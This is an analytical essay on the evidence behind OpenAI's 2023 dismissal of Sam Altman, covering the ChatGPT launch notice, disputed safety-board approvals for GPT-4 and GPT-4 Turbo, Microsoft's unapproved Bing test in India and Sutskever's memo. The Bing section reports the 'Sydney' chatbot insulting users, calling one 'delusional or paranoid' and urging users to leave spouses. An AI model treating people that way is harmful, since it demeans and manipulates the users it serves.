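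OpenAI's directors had more reason to expect a warning before each new chatbot than the Hershey trustees in Hemel's example have before each new chocolate bar. The chocolate only pays for the school, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit existed to make sure that AI benefits humanity, and releasing a model to the public affects whether it does. A closer comparison would be the school opening a second campus without telling its trustees. OpenAI could have used the Hershey example to argue that its board needed no warning, since the trustees presumably expect none before each new bar, but Hemel was not reported as discussing product launches.

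Schizer has the stronger argument about whether the directors should have been told beforehand. None of the three directors is reported to have claimed that the board had to approve the launch, and a short email the day before would have been enough. But given how little anyone expected of ChatGPT, the failure to send one looks more like carelessness than concealment. On its own, it would have been a weak reason to dismiss a chief executive.

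### A missing notice and a false assurance

There is no evidence that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the board in order to avoid a safety review, though news coverage could give that impression. Toner complained about the launch and about safety processes in the same interview, and news reports combined the two complaints in their headlines and summaries. If OpenAI's account of the Deployment Safety Board is right, there was no such review for ChatGPT to go through. McCauley's questioner also treated the launch separately from the incidents involving safety reviews.

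A wrong answer about a review is harder for a board to discover than a launch it wasn't told about. Once the directors had seen ChatGPT on Twitter, they knew what Altman had not told them and could complain about it. A director who hears that a model has passed its review has no reason to ask again. If the answer is false, she will probably find out only by accident or from someone inside the company.

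Someone could reasonably explain not reporting a launch by saying it seemed too small. That explanation doesn't work for a false statement about whether a model had passed a review, because the product's size doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

If a board isn't told about a public release, it can require advance notice of every future one. That rule doesn't solve the problem of false answers, because a chief executive who gives them can also answer falsely about whether he has followed the rule. The board then needs another source of information. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that the directors did not have "a high degree of confidence" that what they were hearing allowed them to make informed decisions. Not being told about ChatGPT in advance would not by itself justify so broad a loss of confidence,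 but false answers about safety reviews would do much more to justify it.

If the directors objected at a board meeting, as Zilis testified, Altman knew from then on that they expected him to tell them about releases, and he could no longer say that it had not occurred to him to do so. The meeting must have taken place before Zilis left the board in 2023, but AIChief gave no date, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the winter meeting at which, by Toner's account, Altman told the directors that three enhancements to GPT-4 had been approved.

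## GPT-4: the features said to be approved and the test in India

Toner gave no example when she complained in May 2024 of "inaccurate information" about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Later accounts describe two, both from the months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In one, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board, the review panel OpenAI ran with Microsoft, had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. In the other, Microsoft let people in India use a version of GPT-4 that the panel had not approved, and Altman did not tell the directors.

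The evidence from either incident alone does not show that Altman lied to the board about a skipped safety review. There is evidence that he said something false about the three additions, but not that OpenAI skipped a review of them. There is good evidence that Microsoft skipped a review before the test in India, but the directors describe not being told about it, rather than being told something false.

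| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and goes on testing it |
| November 2022 | People in India are already using Microsoft's new Bing chatbot |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which runs on the older GPT-3.5 |
| Winter 2022 | Altman tells the directors that the DSB has approved three additions to GPT-4 |
| February 2023 | Microsoft releases a preview of the new Bing |
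| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that the Bing preview used it |
| June 2024 | The New York Times reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without DSB approval |
| March 2025 | The Wall Street Journal publishes an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about Altman |
| May 2026 | The jury in Musk v. Altman hears McCauley and Campbell |

### Three additions to GPT-4

Hagey's book, *The Optimist*, is the main published source for the first incident. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she described the three additions as "somewhat controversial". In *OpenAI #12*, a post about the same excerpt, the blogger thezvi wrote that Altman had "explicitly claimed" the DSB's approval for all three. Neither summary quotes Altman or identifies the additions.

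The "winter 2022" meeting was probably in December 2022 or soon afterwards, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. The early months of 2022 are very unlikely, because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. The DSB could hardly have approved additions to an unfinished model that January.

Court reports of McCauley's testimony describe three variants of ChatGPT rather than three additions to GPT-4, but these are almost certainly the same three items. The accounts otherwise match, including the single approval, and people at the trial often merged the two names. The Mendocino Voice, for example, called GPT-4 Turbo "ChatGPT-4 Turbo". GPT-4 also fits better because OpenAI said it was the first model to which the DSB's process applied.

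Whether the three features were "variants" or "additions" affects how bad the mistake was. A variant is a separate version of the model, which might obviously need its own review. An addition could be anything from a change in tone to a tool that lets the model act on a user's behalf. Hagey's word "controversial" suggests that people inside OpenAI had argued about the features, so they were probably not trivial.

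According to both summaries, Toner discovered that the DSB had approved only one of the features. She must have relied on something besides Altman's word, either the DSB's records or a person who knew what it had decided. The best evidence would be a dated DSB decision and the minutes of the board meeting, but the summaries cite neither, so their readers have to trust Toner's check.

McCauley's testimony helps establish what Altman had told the board, which she could know at first hand as a director. She was in a worse position to know what the DSB had decided, and may have learned that from Toner. Her agreement under oath that the incident counted against Altman is useful corroboration, but she and Toner may not be independent sources on the DSB's decision, which is what makes his statement false.

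Even if both summaries are right, OpenAI may not have skipped a review, because GPT-4 was not yet on sale. The DSB could have approved the other two additions before the release, or OpenAI could have dropped them. Neither summary alleges that the company released them unapproved. Toner's check may have come early enough to matter, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that it came "later", which could mean days or months.

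A false assurance is still a serious matter when no release follows from it, because the independent directors couldn't test GPT-4 themselves.

### How Altman could have been wrong honestly

The most plausible innocent explanation is that Altman misunderstood what the DSB had approved. It was unclear, at least to outsiders, whether a new version of an approved model needed its own review. If the DSB had approved GPT-4 with one of the additions, Altman might have assumed that the approval covered the other two. But this explanation is less plausible if he claimed three approvals, as thezvi wrote, because someone who thought one approval covered everything would more likely mention only one.

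He may also have spoken too soon. OpenAI was still testing and changing GPT-4 that winter, and if his staff expected the approvals to come through, he could have told the directors that the DSB had approved the features before it had. Chief executives often describe nearly finished work as finished, but doing so here would have been careless, because the directors needed to know whether the review was finished.

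Toner's own testimony makes confusion more likely. According to Robertson and colleagues, she compared AI development to alchemy, meaning that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. If the DSB's methods were as "slapdash" as she suggested, even people inside OpenAI may have found its decisions hard to follow. But an executive who knew that the process was loose had more reason to check before vouching for it.

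Altman was wrong about two additions rather than one, but the second error adds little evidence of dishonesty, because a single mistake about the scope of the approval would have produced both. The fact that both errors favoured him also proves little. A careless executive would sometimes claim too many approvals and sometimes too few, but the directors would have had no reason to hold the second kind of error against him. Their list of complaints would therefore contain only errors in his favour, whether he was careless or dishonest.

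Brockman and Sutskever, who both worked at OpenAI and sat on the board, might have been able to correct Altman. If they were at the meeting and knew what the DSB had decided, they didn't correct a false statement. If they were there and didn't know, the status of the approvals was unclear even to the company's president and its chief scientist, which makes it easier to believe that Altman made an honest mistake.

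Altman's reaction would be better evidence of his intentions than the statement itself. An executive who had made a mistake would probably correct it with the whole board once someone pointed it out, while one who was bluffing would be more likely to change the subject or offer a new reason, as Toner says Altman and Brockman did when she questioned their case against D'Angelo. The summaries of Hagey's account do not include his reaction or whether Toner confronted him.

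thezvi, who has argued since 2023 that Altman's conduct justified the firing, sees only two possibilities: either the directors had a duty to fire Altman, or they "are outright lying about what happened". This leaves out the likeliest alternative. The directors could be truthful about what Altman said and what Toner found, yet wrong to infer that he knew better. He might still have been too unreliable to keep.

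### The Bing test in India

In February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. Within days, users were publishing long conversations in which the chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, insulted them or tried to persuade them to leave their spouses. Reporters soon found that people in India had used it months earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated the public testing to November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

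The Indian users had similar complaints. Semafor found a Microsoft forum post from a woman the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know which product the users meant and asked whether it was "a Bing issue". Fortune (2023) reported that when a user named Gupta, apparently the same woman, said she might share screenshots of the exchange, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt" and told her she was "delusional or paranoid".

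At that point the story was about a rude chatbot, and few outsiders could have known that it involved GPT-4. When OpenAI announced the model in March, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running on an early version of it for the past five weeks, according to Fortune (2023). That period began only with the preview's launch in February 2023, so anyone relying on the statement would have concluded that the public first used GPT-4 then, and would have had no reason to look at what had happened in India.

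The connection became public on 4 June 2024, a week after Toner's podcast interview, in a New York Times article by Kevin Roose about OpenAI insiders who accused the company of recklessness. Senator Warren's office (2024) wrote in a letter to Altman that August that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed course after a former OpenAI employee's report and questions from the press. Warren's office also described an "admission" by Microsoft that people in India had used an early version of GPT-4 before its safety approval.

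The India incident is better supported than the three additions. The accusation came from a former employee, not one of the directors who had fired Altman, and Microsoft, which ran the test, eventually accepted it. Microsoft had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that it had bypassed a safety panel it helped to run. Senator Warren's letter is not independent evidence, since it relied on the Times.

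Microsoft's first denial may have been an attempt to hide the test, or an honest mistake by people who did not know which model Bing had used in one country a year and a half earlier. If Microsoft's representatives could be wrong about that, Altman could have been unaware of the test in 2022. He had less excuse, though, because GPT-4 was his company's most important unreleased product.

### Did a test need approval?

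Microsoft could have argued that a limited test was not a release. Software companies routinely try unfinished products on small groups of users, and these trials would be pointless if each one counted as a release. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a related point when he said the February conversations had revealed things that "would be impossible to discover in the lab". If he was right, a small public test was a sensible way to find problems before a larger launch.

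This defence is difficult because, by Microsoft's own account, the DSB's rules covered deployment in a product as well as a model's first release. Members of the public in India were using the chatbot and complaining about it on a forum, so Microsoft had deployed it to them, whatever the company called the exercise internally. The process was already a year old, so Microsoft could not say that the rule came later.

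Scott's argument also assumes that the company learns from its tests. Users had complained about the chatbot's hostility on Microsoft's own forum months before the February launch, yet it was still hostile at launch, and Microsoft then had to limit conversations to five turns. One baffled customer service representative doesn't prove that the engineers weren't reading the complaints. But either they missed them, or they knew about the problem and launched without solving it.

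The Indian users also got the model early in its testing. After training ended, OpenAI spent about seven months evaluating GPT-4, trying to provoke bad behaviour and adding safeguards before its own release. About three of those months had passed by November. Some of what happened in India may have come from how Microsoft built the model into Bing, which would have been a reason to review the combined product too.

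As far as the reports show, none of this harmed anyone very much. thezvi suggested that records of Sydney's behaviour had a more lasting effect by entering the data used to train later models and "plausibly" influencing all of them. Even if that is true, the India test can have contributed little, because the February launch produced far more conversations, and newspapers around the world printed them.

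### Campbell's view of the risk

Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, testified in person on 7 May 2026. She told the jury that the model Microsoft had used in India posed no great risk, but she was troubled by the precedent of deploying a model before the DSB had reviewed it.

Campbell's concession is more credible because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and it would have helped them more if she had described the test as dangerous. She had also been disappointed by OpenAI. In 2024 she worked on its AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and she left after learning that the company would dissolve the team. Her view of the India test is still moderate, and it does not depend on Altman's motives.

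Her argument is that a safety review is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. If a company can skip the review whenever it already believes a model is safe, the review will apply only to models the company already suspects and miss those whose dangers nobody has noticed. A company should also establish that a rule is binding while it is easy to follow. If it ignores the rule for a fairly harmless model, it will find it harder to insist on the rule for a dangerous one, when more money is at stake and the partner can point to the earlier exception.

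The precedent was worse because GPT-4 was the DSB's first case, and people would have been learning from it how seriously to take the process. Microsoft's later statement that GPT-4 had gone through the review can be true of the eventual launch, but it leaves out that people in India had used the model before the DSB approved it.

A sensible process might well exempt small tests, because a panel that has to review every one will either delay useful work or start approving requests without reading them. But the DSB should then have written the exemption in advance, with a limit on the number of users or the length of the test. Microsoft could not fairly exempt itself after deciding that it wanted to go ahead.

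In the parts of her deposition that the jury saw, McCauley said that doubts had been growing about whether the nonprofit exercised meaningful oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". She had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, and described "repeated crisis events" caused by his behaviour. The directors were also hearing that other people at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty. If so, they had to worry about whether they could rely on anyone who reported to him, including people who might otherwise have told them about a skipped review.

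Campbell and McCauley were both thinking about later, more powerful models, which explains how the directors could treat a test that did little harm as a reason to dismiss someone. The India test is therefore a strong reason only if it was typical of how OpenAI handled reviews, and a single case cannot establish that.

### Who knew, and what the directors were told

Microsoft knew it was running a test, and some people at OpenAI evidently knew too, since Microsoft acted against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation. It is less clear whether that advice came from Altman or even reached him. A chief executive would normally hear that the company's largest partner was about to ignore its advice on its most important model, so Altman probably knew, but this is not evidence of what he was told or when.

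The accounts also differ on how responsible Altman was. thezvi wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, which implies that he could have stopped it. If OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft deserves most of the blame for the skipped review, and Altman's fault may be limited to what he did afterwards. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI objected, lost the argument and let the matter drop. Microsoft already had the model, and OpenAI had no obvious way to take it back.

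The accounts agree that Altman did not tell the directors afterwards. Windows Central, reporting on the excerpt in 2025, added that he had been "in attendance but still didn't share the information", apparently referring to a board meeting. If he attended a long discussion of GPT-4 and knew about the test in India, his silence is hard to explain by a lack of opportunity.

The India test was under way in November, and the meeting about the three additions probably took place in December or later. If so, members of the public had already used a version of GPT-4 that the DSB had not approved when Altman told the directors what it had approved. A director who heard about the approvals would have assumed that the process was working. If Altman knew about the test by then, leaving it out would have given her a false impression even if all three approvals were genuine.

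The omission is harder to excuse than his silence about ChatGPT, because the India test involved the company's newest model and a breach of one of its few formal safety rules. It also involved Microsoft, and directors about to vote on Microsoft's $10 billion investment would have wanted to know how it had treated the safety panel the two companies shared.

The investment gave Altman a possible motive for keeping quiet, since a row with Microsoft could have endangered the deal. But having a motive doesn't mean he acted on it. He may have thought the problem was Microsoft's to explain, or that the DSB was dealing with it. No published rule required him or the DSB to report a breach to the directors. He could therefore have followed the published rules and still failed to tell the board something it needed to know.

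Later coverage made the incident look both bigger and more disputed than it was. Business Today (2025) presented Hagey's findings to Indian readers as the "India angle" to the firing, although McCauley treated the test as one of several incidents. Windows Central followed its account of the India test by saying that OpenAI's lead counsel had "refuted the allegations", which reads like a denial that the test took place. In thezvi's fuller summary, the lawyer's denial concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, and contradicts Altman rather than his accusers. Windows Central probably confused the two disputes.

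### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's reply to Toner in May 2024 understandably did not address either incident, since she had not described them. The company told Fortune (2024) that it was "disappointed" that she kept returning to the subject, and cited the WilmerHale review's conclusion that concerns about product safety had not led to the firing. That conclusion is compatible with both stories, in which the directors complained about wrong or missing information.

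Senator Warren asked about reviews more directly in her letter, which set a deadline of 22 August 2024. She requested a detailed account of every occasion on which an OpenAI product had "bypassed safety protocols", and of any circumstances in which the company would permit this. She also asked for the DSB's capability threshold, an explanation of how the panel reached decisions, and a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule them. Answers would have largely settled whether Microsoft broke a binding rule in India and whether one approval could cover three additions.

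Altman had another opportunity when he testified on 12 May 2026, five days after the jury heard McCauley and Campbell. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him whether he was "completely trustworthy" and questioned him about the directors' accusations of dishonesty. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman mostly asked Molo to direct him to specific testimony or said that he wasn't aware of the accusations. Asking for specific testimony was fair, because nobody can usefully rebut a general charge of lying. But McCauley's testimony about the three additions was specific, and asking Altman what he had believed the DSB had approved, and who had told him, would have tested him more than asking whether he was trustworthy.

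## GPT-4 Turbo: Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memo

McCauley's third incident involving a safety review concerned GPT-4 Turbo, the updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI prepared in 2023. The evidence is better for this incident because Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, described under oath a conversation she had taken part in. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB, and she said this was untrue. No account has him telling the directors this, so the incident is not an example of Toner's complaint on the podcast that Altman gave the board inaccurate information.

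The jury watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. She said that after Altman spoke to her, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. She said she found "misalignment" between the two men, and that what they were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

A lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, "as you understand it", and she answered "No." Peters wrote that Altman had lied to her. Futurism's *Under Oath* wrote that he had "incorrectly told her" the lawyers had cleared the model, which is closer to what she established. Murati knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she is not reported to have heard what Kwon told Altman, and whether Altman lied depends on that.

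Kwon might have given Altman a hedged answer, for example that the agreement with Microsoft arguably did not cover a new version of a model the DSB had already reviewed. The published rules did not settle that question. Altman could then have passed on "arguably not" as "no". Wang reported that at the trial Altman blamed "misunderstandings" for his troubles with the board and said he "was not trying to deceive the board". He was speaking generally, but a misunderstanding is the obvious innocent explanation here too.

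An earlier version of the story is worse for Altman. In March 2025, thezvi, summarising Keach Hagey's reporting, wrote that the head lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to him. A flat denial is harder to explain as a careless paraphrase than "misalignment" is. But this is a blogger's summary of a reporter's account, and the lawyer may have meant only that he never put his opinion so strongly.

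It would also have been a poor lie, because Murati could check it by asking one colleague, and she did. Someone planning to dodge the review would have chosen a reason harder to check. But a man who habitually tells each colleague whatever is convenient does not plan so far ahead, and Murati complained that Altman had this habit. Khaleej Times quoted her as worried about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

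### Which model it was, and whether the DSB reviewed it

Peters described the model only as new and as one of OpenAI's GPT models. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker. A year earlier, thezvi's summary had named the same model and made the same claim about the lawyers. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Ilya Sutskever before the trial, she asked him about Kwon, the DSB and "the Turbo matter" together. All of them almost certainly meant the same incident.

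Accounts conflict over whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB. Murati testified that it did. A day after the jury heard her, Musk's lawyer, Molo, put a hypothetical to Schizer that assumed it had not, The Mendocino Voice reported. thezvi also wrote of a "decision not to go through the safety board".

Murati is the most reliable of these sources because she was the executive who dealt with the matter, while Molo was posing a hypothetical and thezvi was summarising an article. Her account does flatter her, since it shows her insisting on the rules, and a dated DSB decision would be better evidence than her memory. But unless such a record contradicts her, it is fair to conclude that GPT-4 Turbo had its review. That leaves only one part of Molo's hypothetical, the false statement.

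thezvi considered the statement the real offence in any case. Releasing this model without a DSB review "was not crazy", he wrote, but lying about the lawyer's opinion was "highly unacceptable". That is a sensible distinction. If Altman thought a second review of much the same model was a waste of time, he could have argued for an exemption and let Murati, Kwon and Microsoft disagree with him. By citing a legal decision that did not exist, he would have ended the argument before anyone could have it.

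The safeguard worked because Murati checked Altman's claim. She was senior enough to question the chief executive and could go directly to the general counsel. A product manager might well have taken Altman's word that the lawyers had cleared a model. There is no sign in Murati's testimony, as reported, that the process would have caught the mistake if she had not checked.

A false statement to Murati could in one respect have done more damage than one to the directors, because she was in a position to decide whether a model went to the DSB, while the directors did not review models. If she had believed Altman, GPT-4 Turbo might have been released without review. If a director had then asked her about it, she could have answered in good faith, but wrongly, that the lawyers saw no need for a review.

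### How the complaint reached the directors

Murati had first taken her complaints to Altman himself. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) described a document dated 30 September 2022 that she apparently shared with Altman. In it, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus while trying to do everything fast. She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her so that she would not hear them from others. She wrote that he often told her some team was failing, but also that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong.

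The passages Field quoted from Murati's document do not mention safety reviews. Murati wrote that OpenAI's most cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it. The document, written two months before ChatGPT's launch, supports the claim by Musk's lawyers that OpenAI had such a target, but not that Microsoft set it.

It was apparently hard to take such complaints further. According to thezvi's summary, Murati objected that Greg Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is accurate, it matters more to the directors' case than the quarrel with Brockman, because executives were the only people likely to correct what Altman told the board. But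 a chief executive could have a good reason to want a witness at meetings during a difficult period with a senior colleague.

In autumn 2023 the complaints reached the directors through conversations and a document. Toner said on the podcast that two executives, evidently Murati and Sutskever, described their experiences to the directors in a series of conversations, mostly in October. Fortune reported that in her trial testimony she called Sutskever's approach to the directors a starting point for the decision.

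Sutskever explained the memo's origin in a deposition on 1 October 2025, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had already told the independent directors what he thought of Altman when one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then wrote the 52-page memo and sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman became aware of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

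On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He later confirmed that this was his view at the time and that he thought the right response was "Termination". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever said he included them "to paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence".

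Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever had gathered evidence for the board for about a year, while Wang wrote that it was months. In the deposition, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removal was not feasible until several directors left. He had been waiting for a board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The deposition is the better guide because it gives his own words at length, and because it would be strange to collect evidence for a year and then rely almost entirely on a colleague's screenshots.

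Sutskever had made up his mind about Altman before he compiled the memo, so he gave the directors a case against Altman, which is what they had asked for. Because the memo began with a director's request for screenshots, it was unlikely to include the times Altman had been straightforward.

### What Sutskever had not checked

Eddy went through the memo with Sutskever and asked, item by item, where he had got his information.

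| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Person he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the DSB | Murati, including her screenshots | Kwon |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
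| Altman set Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against Murati | Murati | None named |
| Altman retaliated subtly against Murati for her feedback | Material from Murati, including her review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who was present at meetings between them |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how he would run the company | His own experience | Not applicable |

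Eddy represented OpenAI and picked the items that suited her client, so her selection is not a fair sample of the memo's 52 pages. The result is still poor for a document meant to justify dismissing a chief executive. Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me".

Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Eddy asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, although he had thought he did at the time. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this" and now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

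That concession weakens the memo more than the underlying story. A director who read the memo's section on the DSB in 2023 was reading Sutskever's account of Murati's account of a disagreement between Altman and Kwon. Murati has since told the story herself under oath, so it no longer depends on Sutskever. The directors didn't have to rely on him in 2023 either, because Murati was also talking to them and they could question her. Her screenshots were also better evidence than gossip, because a genuine message from Kwon would show what Kwon told her, whoever forwarded it.

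Neither Sutskever nor the screenshots could supply a second source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one informant has a 10% chance of having badly misjudged Altman. If ten informants who have never compared notes each report one incident, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if one informant reports all ten incidents, the chance that every report is slanted in the same way is still about 10%. Adding pages to the memo did not help, because most of them came from Murati. Reuters reported Sutskever's testimony that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", so by the autumn they had had plenty of time to reinforce each other's opinions.

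In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he listed Peter Welinder as a witness. Someone who wanted to keep weak evidence from scrutiny would not have done that. He did not know whether anyone had followed up on McGrew and Ryder. To his knowledge, nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. He recalled no discussion among the directors of talking to the people he had named, though he could not speak for conversations he was not part of.

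The directors' need for secrecy was a good reason not to ask Kwon whether Altman had lied about his legal advice. But it hardly prevented them from asking whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through the DSB, since a director of a nonprofit with a safety mission might ask that at any time. If Murati is right, the answer would have been yes, and the directors would have known that they were dealing with a false statement rather than a skipped review.

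Sutskever had financial reasons to go easy on OpenAI. He still held a stake in it that had grown in value since he left in 2024, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* called him one of its largest known individual shareholders. His regret about second-hand knowledge helped the company, but it came with checkable details about people he had never asked, which makes it believable. He also said no when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view.

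Sutskever's one first-hand item in the table has a different weakness, which is that he was the injured party. He said Altman had lied by telling him and Pachocki conflicting things. According to thezvi's summary, Altman had promised each of them that he could direct OpenAI's research, the company lost months of productivity as a result, and this was when Sutskever began looking to replace Altman. The complaint is serious, and Sutskever was in a position to know. When Eddy asked whether he had perceived the conflicting statements as lying, Sutskever's lawyer objected before he answered.

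### A management complaint about a safety review

Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job in a complex organisation and was asking him to "lead with clarity" and not undermine her. Field linked the remark to the complaints in her 2022 document, while Peters used the GPT-4 Turbo dispute to illustrate it, so it is not certain that she meant it to cover both. But it fits both, since she described the problem in the DSB episode as two colleagues giving her different versions of a decision she had to carry out.

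This counts against the popular idea that OpenAI's executives turned on Altman because he was releasing dangerous systems. Murati is not reported to have said that GPT-4 Turbo was unsafe or that Altman wanted to avoid finding out whether it was. The rest of the memo also counts against that idea. Eddy questioned Sutskever about jobs, promises, feedback and feuds, some of them years old. In one, Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. His complaint was about indecision and involved neither a lie nor a safety issue.

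Bad management can still harm safety, though, because somebody has to decide that a model needs a review before release, tell the right people and wait for the result. If the chief executive gives different people different versions of what the rules require, reviews will be missed even if he has nothing against them. It made little practical difference to the directors whether Altman was hostile to the DSB or just careless about what he said of it, but the distinction matters a lot to anyone who wants to call him a liar.

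Another part of Sutskever's deposition gives some support to the view that the directors were pursuing a safety agenda. He said that on the weekend after the firing, they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and presented their company as the more cautious of the two. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all as he remembered it. He said the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles, and he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first.

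The proposal is awkward for Toner, but it dates from after Altman's dismissal, when the company was in revolt and had no permanent chief executive. It is better evidence of whom the directors were willing to trust with OpenAI than of why they had dismissed him. Sutskever was also not simply Toner's ally. He had thought her paper praising Anthropic was a strange thing for an OpenAI director to publish, and had at one point supported asking her to leave the board.

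### Why both executives backed his return

Within days of the firing, Murati and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's reinstatement, with Murati's name first. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she and other executives had given the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise.

Field described 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. She told him that things were going "very bad", that the directors did not want him in their meeting, and that she hoped Satya Nadella of Microsoft could "help undo this". Later that morning she wrote to Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Her messages do not suggest that she was reluctantly going along with her staff.

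thezvi wrote that the directors did not tell Murati why they had fired Altman when they asked her to replace him. But in one of her texts to Altman, she said they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Both can be right if the directors explained their reasons late in the weekend. The reasons can hardly have surprised her, since she had supplied so much of the material herself.

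Neither executive's change of side shows that the accusations were false. People can believe that their chief executive misleads them and still prefer keeping him to losing their company, particularly when its collapse seems imminent. Sutskever explained that he had feared OpenAI would be destroyed. The reversals are, however, evidence against the idea that either executive thought Altman too dangerous to be left in charge whatever the consequences. Sutskever has since become resigned on the question of who should be in charge, saying in his deposition that whoever ends up controlling artificial general intelligence will most likely be skilled in the ways of power, and that choosing such a person would be "like choosing between different politicians".

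In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast that the executives had "since tried to kinda minimize what they told us", and she insisted that the conversations had been serious. Transformer took her to mean Murati, who had played down her part after the New York Times reported it. Toner was harsher in her deposition, where she said that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision. She said that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", and that Murati had wanted the board to legitimise the firing before she would serve as interim chief executive.

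Murati's change of sides had helped push Toner off the board, so some bitterness is to be expected. But the documents support Toner on the main point. Murati supplied the screenshots, had put her complaints in writing a year before, and was first on the list of employees demanding Altman's return. By 2026, however, "minimize" no longer described Murati's account of the facts. She told the jury that Altman had not told her the truth about the legal department, and she stood by her earlier criticisms.

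Murati and Toner still disagree about what Murati wanted. Toner recalled Murati and Sutskever saying that Altman was not the right person to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence and that they did not believe he could change. Murati testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive. Toner may have combined what the two said, and the bluntest remarks sound more like Sutskever, who favoured dismissal. Alternatively, Murati may have said it in October and changed her mind in November, once she saw what removing him would do to the company.

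If Murati never asked for Altman's removal, the directors made a serious mistake in counting on her support. According to thezvi, they also kept quiet about their reasons largely to protect her as a source. The hundreds of employees who signed the letter below her name therefore could not have known how much of the case against Altman had come from her.

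## The Startup Fund and the effort to remove Toner

Of the four examples Toner gave on the podcast, one concerned an investment fund that Altman owned and another her own seat on the board. Neither was about OpenAI's models, but her argument that the directors could no longer believe Altman rests on them as well as on the safety reviews. Altman should have told the directors about the fund, but there is no good evidence that he profited from it. The evidence that he misstated a colleague's opinion of Toner is stronger, though the public knows of it mainly through Toner, who had the most reason to resent him.

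### Whose fund it was

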